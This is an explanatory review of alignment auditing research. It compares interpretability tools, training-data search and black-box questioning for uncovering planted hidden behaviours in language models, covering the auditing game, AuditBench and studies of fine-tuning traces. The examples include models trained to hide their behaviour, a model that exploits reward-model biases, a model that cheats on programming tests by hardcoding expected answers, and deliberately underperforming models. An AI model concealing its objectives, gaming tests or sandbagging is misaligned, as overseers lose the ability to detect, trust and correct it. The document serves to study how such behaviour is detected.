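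Three of the four teams found the objective, but later accounts credit different tools. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, say that teams identified it by inspecting SAE features, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this model relied crucially on access to the training data. Both could be right, since an investigator can use a feature to decide what to search for in the data. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, especially as people differ in skill and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

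AI agents can play the game repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* let one agent chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent.

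The SAE and the data search may also not have been separate sources of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been an elaborate way to search for incriminating text, as Balasubramanian and Feizi suspected of SAEs in general.

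### The same model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model to test their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that included none of the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to show that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

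| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Early training data only, including the invented documents | No gain; search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents without training data won 12% of the time with the NLA and almost never with only conversation or SAE tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an NLA explanation that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The NLA mostly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

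The middle row is good evidence for the sceptic. Agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA was almost a distraction for them. Agents with all the data had the same documents but did worse because they mainly searched the later stages of training. Removing data from the search therefore gave agents a hint about where to look. A developer investigating a real fault wouldn't get that hint, and would also be unlikely to find a document that explains the fault in plain English.

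Some of the NLA's advantage could come from the verbaliser, the part that writes the explanations. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford paper, and its explanations might have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activations. However, when the researchers trained an NLA on a later layer, its explanations often named particular biases but not reward models. This counts against that possibility, because a verbaliser that ignored the activations should have mentioned reward models at either layer. A more direct test would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward models.

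The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because an earlier study had located a reward-model feature there. An investigator with a new model would have to try several layers, and training an NLA for each takes a lot of compute. The scoring may also have helped the NLA. The researchers thought the previous scoring rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. That seems reasonable, but the result then depends partly on what counts as showing the cause.

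### AuditBench

One model with one objective is a narrow test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them. One model flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

The researchers trained half the models on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, some more thoroughly than others.

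An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could chat with the model every time. It then made ten predictions and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This is a lenient test, since an agent that always guessed flattery, excessive agreement and self-promotion would be right about some models without asking them anything. A control agent with no access to the models would show how often guessing alone succeeds.

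| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Black-box, with a second model writing the prompts: starting the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Black-box, with a second model writing the prompts: having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Black-box, with a second model writing the prompts: having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
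| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful black-box tools simply try 20 or 100 prompts at once and return all the results. A tool that has the model write the user's messages was especially good at exposing the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The model repeatedly wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the interpretability tools helped.

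The five interpretability tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates activations in a middle layer into likely next words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). They helped most on the 14 models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training not to confess, where the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with plain chat. They made little difference on the models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On the models with the stronger training, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate, by 3.5 percentage points for those taught with documents and 3.8 for those taught with conversations. The four groups are equal in size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

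SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group, but an SAE helped in one case. The agent found a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the SAE, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which always returned results from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could give the best black-box tools a hint about a subject and get new examples on it. An SAE tool that let the agent choose the prompts might do better, since a feature related to regulation is more likely to activate on prompts about regulation.

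Questioning a model doesn't always work either. On the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training not to confess, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game by Taylor and others in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

AuditBench compares interpretability tools with questioning a model, not with reading its training data, so it doesn't test the sceptic's original objection. Reading the data would probably have worked much better than either. A document-trained model learned from 40,000 documents about its behaviour, and anyone who read a few of them would know what the behaviour was. For the other models, half of the 6,000 example conversations came from scenarios built around the behaviour. AuditBench is more relevant to an outside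 auditor who can use a model but can't see its training data. It is also relevant to claims that can only be checked by examining the model, because a model may never learn a behaviour that its training documents describe.

### Evidence that an agent doesn't use

Some tools that seemed informative on their own didn't help the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure how informative a tool was, they had a language model read each piece of its output and decide whether it pointed towards the planted behaviour. This was easier than the agent's task because the judge already knew the behaviour, while the agent had to think of it first.

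One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows about the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. An agent can also misread evidence from a black-box tool. Summaries of conversations with another model clearly described that model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent took this for flattery.

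The agent also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. This is why it helped so much to have a second model write many prompts, since the agent no longer had to think of good prompts or keep trying. In other runs, the agent started the model's reply with words the model would probably have used anyway, so it learned nothing new.

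A tool can even make an investigation worse. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model and summarises them, had mixed effects. With its summaries, the agent identified excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The agent also questioned the model about a third as often, and used many of its questions to check ideas from the summaries. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

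The tool-to-agent gap may be due as much to Haiku 4.5 as to the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve, and a more capable agent might have recognised the programming clue. But a more capable agent would probably also ask better questions in plain chat, so the tool's advantage wouldn't necessarily grow.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to read

Planted faults are a useful test only if tools that find them can also find faults that arise by accident. Casper and colleagues warned that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which could make trojans much easier to find than real faults. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

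They studied 33 models whose fine-tuning had covered only a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose fine-tuning pushes every activation by 0.5 in a direction that represents cakes, and also causes changes that vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 5. The push would be hard to notice in a single text, but averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the other changes to about 5/√10,000 = 0.05, a tenth of the push.

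The difference revealed the subject the model was trained on, even though the text was unrelated to it. For the model trained on cakes, the researchers translated the difference into words and got "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking.

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. After at most five prompts, each sent to both versions of the model, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. With the activation results and no prompts, it did so for 82%. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

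This is a much better result for interpretability than AuditBench's, but it probably depends a lot on how the models learned. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can make better predictions during fine-tuning by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the difference from the activations. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Broader chat training left little or no trace.

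The July 2026 study by Szablewski and colleagues shows that the training method can matter as much as the choice of interpretability tool. They taught two small language models three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method. This control, which AuditBench lacks, is important because a model that mentions submarines more often would be easier to detect.

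An investigator using activation oracles identified the habits of these models 41.1% of the time on average. The average was only 10.8% for models trained with one method, which was meant to resemble the way a fault might arise by accident. In this method, the researchers altered part of a model's original training data and repeated that stage of training, instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

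The researchers trained another 96 models on responses from the first group. These models learned the habits about as well, but the investigator identified the habits only 16.3% of the time. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style that left its own trace in the first group, and the later models never saw that data. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

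The two studies found different effects from mixing in unrelated data to hide a planted fault. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones substantially reduced the trace. Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated and relevant data in equal amounts and compared eight pairs of models. Mixing made the habit harder to identify in two pairs, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the training data differed and the eight comparisons used activation oracles, which Minder and colleagues didn't use. But benchmark developers can't assume that adding unrelated data makes a planted fault realistic.

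The three habits are simple, and the models have only about a billion weights, so larger models with more serious faults might behave differently. Still, the study is good evidence that a tool's score on one set of planted faults may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

This makes AuditBench's poor results for interpretability tools somewhat more convincing. If narrow fine-tuning makes faults unusually easy to read from activations, those tools had an advantage and still did worse than the best black-box tools. Training the models not to confess should also have helped interpretability tools, by making direct questions less useful. But the planted faults favoured some black-box tools too. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will readily write similar documents when asked to continue plain text, and the best black-box tool had a success rate of over 80% on those models.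 Faults that were not planted might not show up in either the activations or the text a model writes this way.

AuditBench did not include the comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning that worked well for Minder and colleagues. That method might have beaten the black-box tools, but it needs an earlier version of the model without the fault. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real frontier models have no natural version to compare with, and their tools generally did worse without one.
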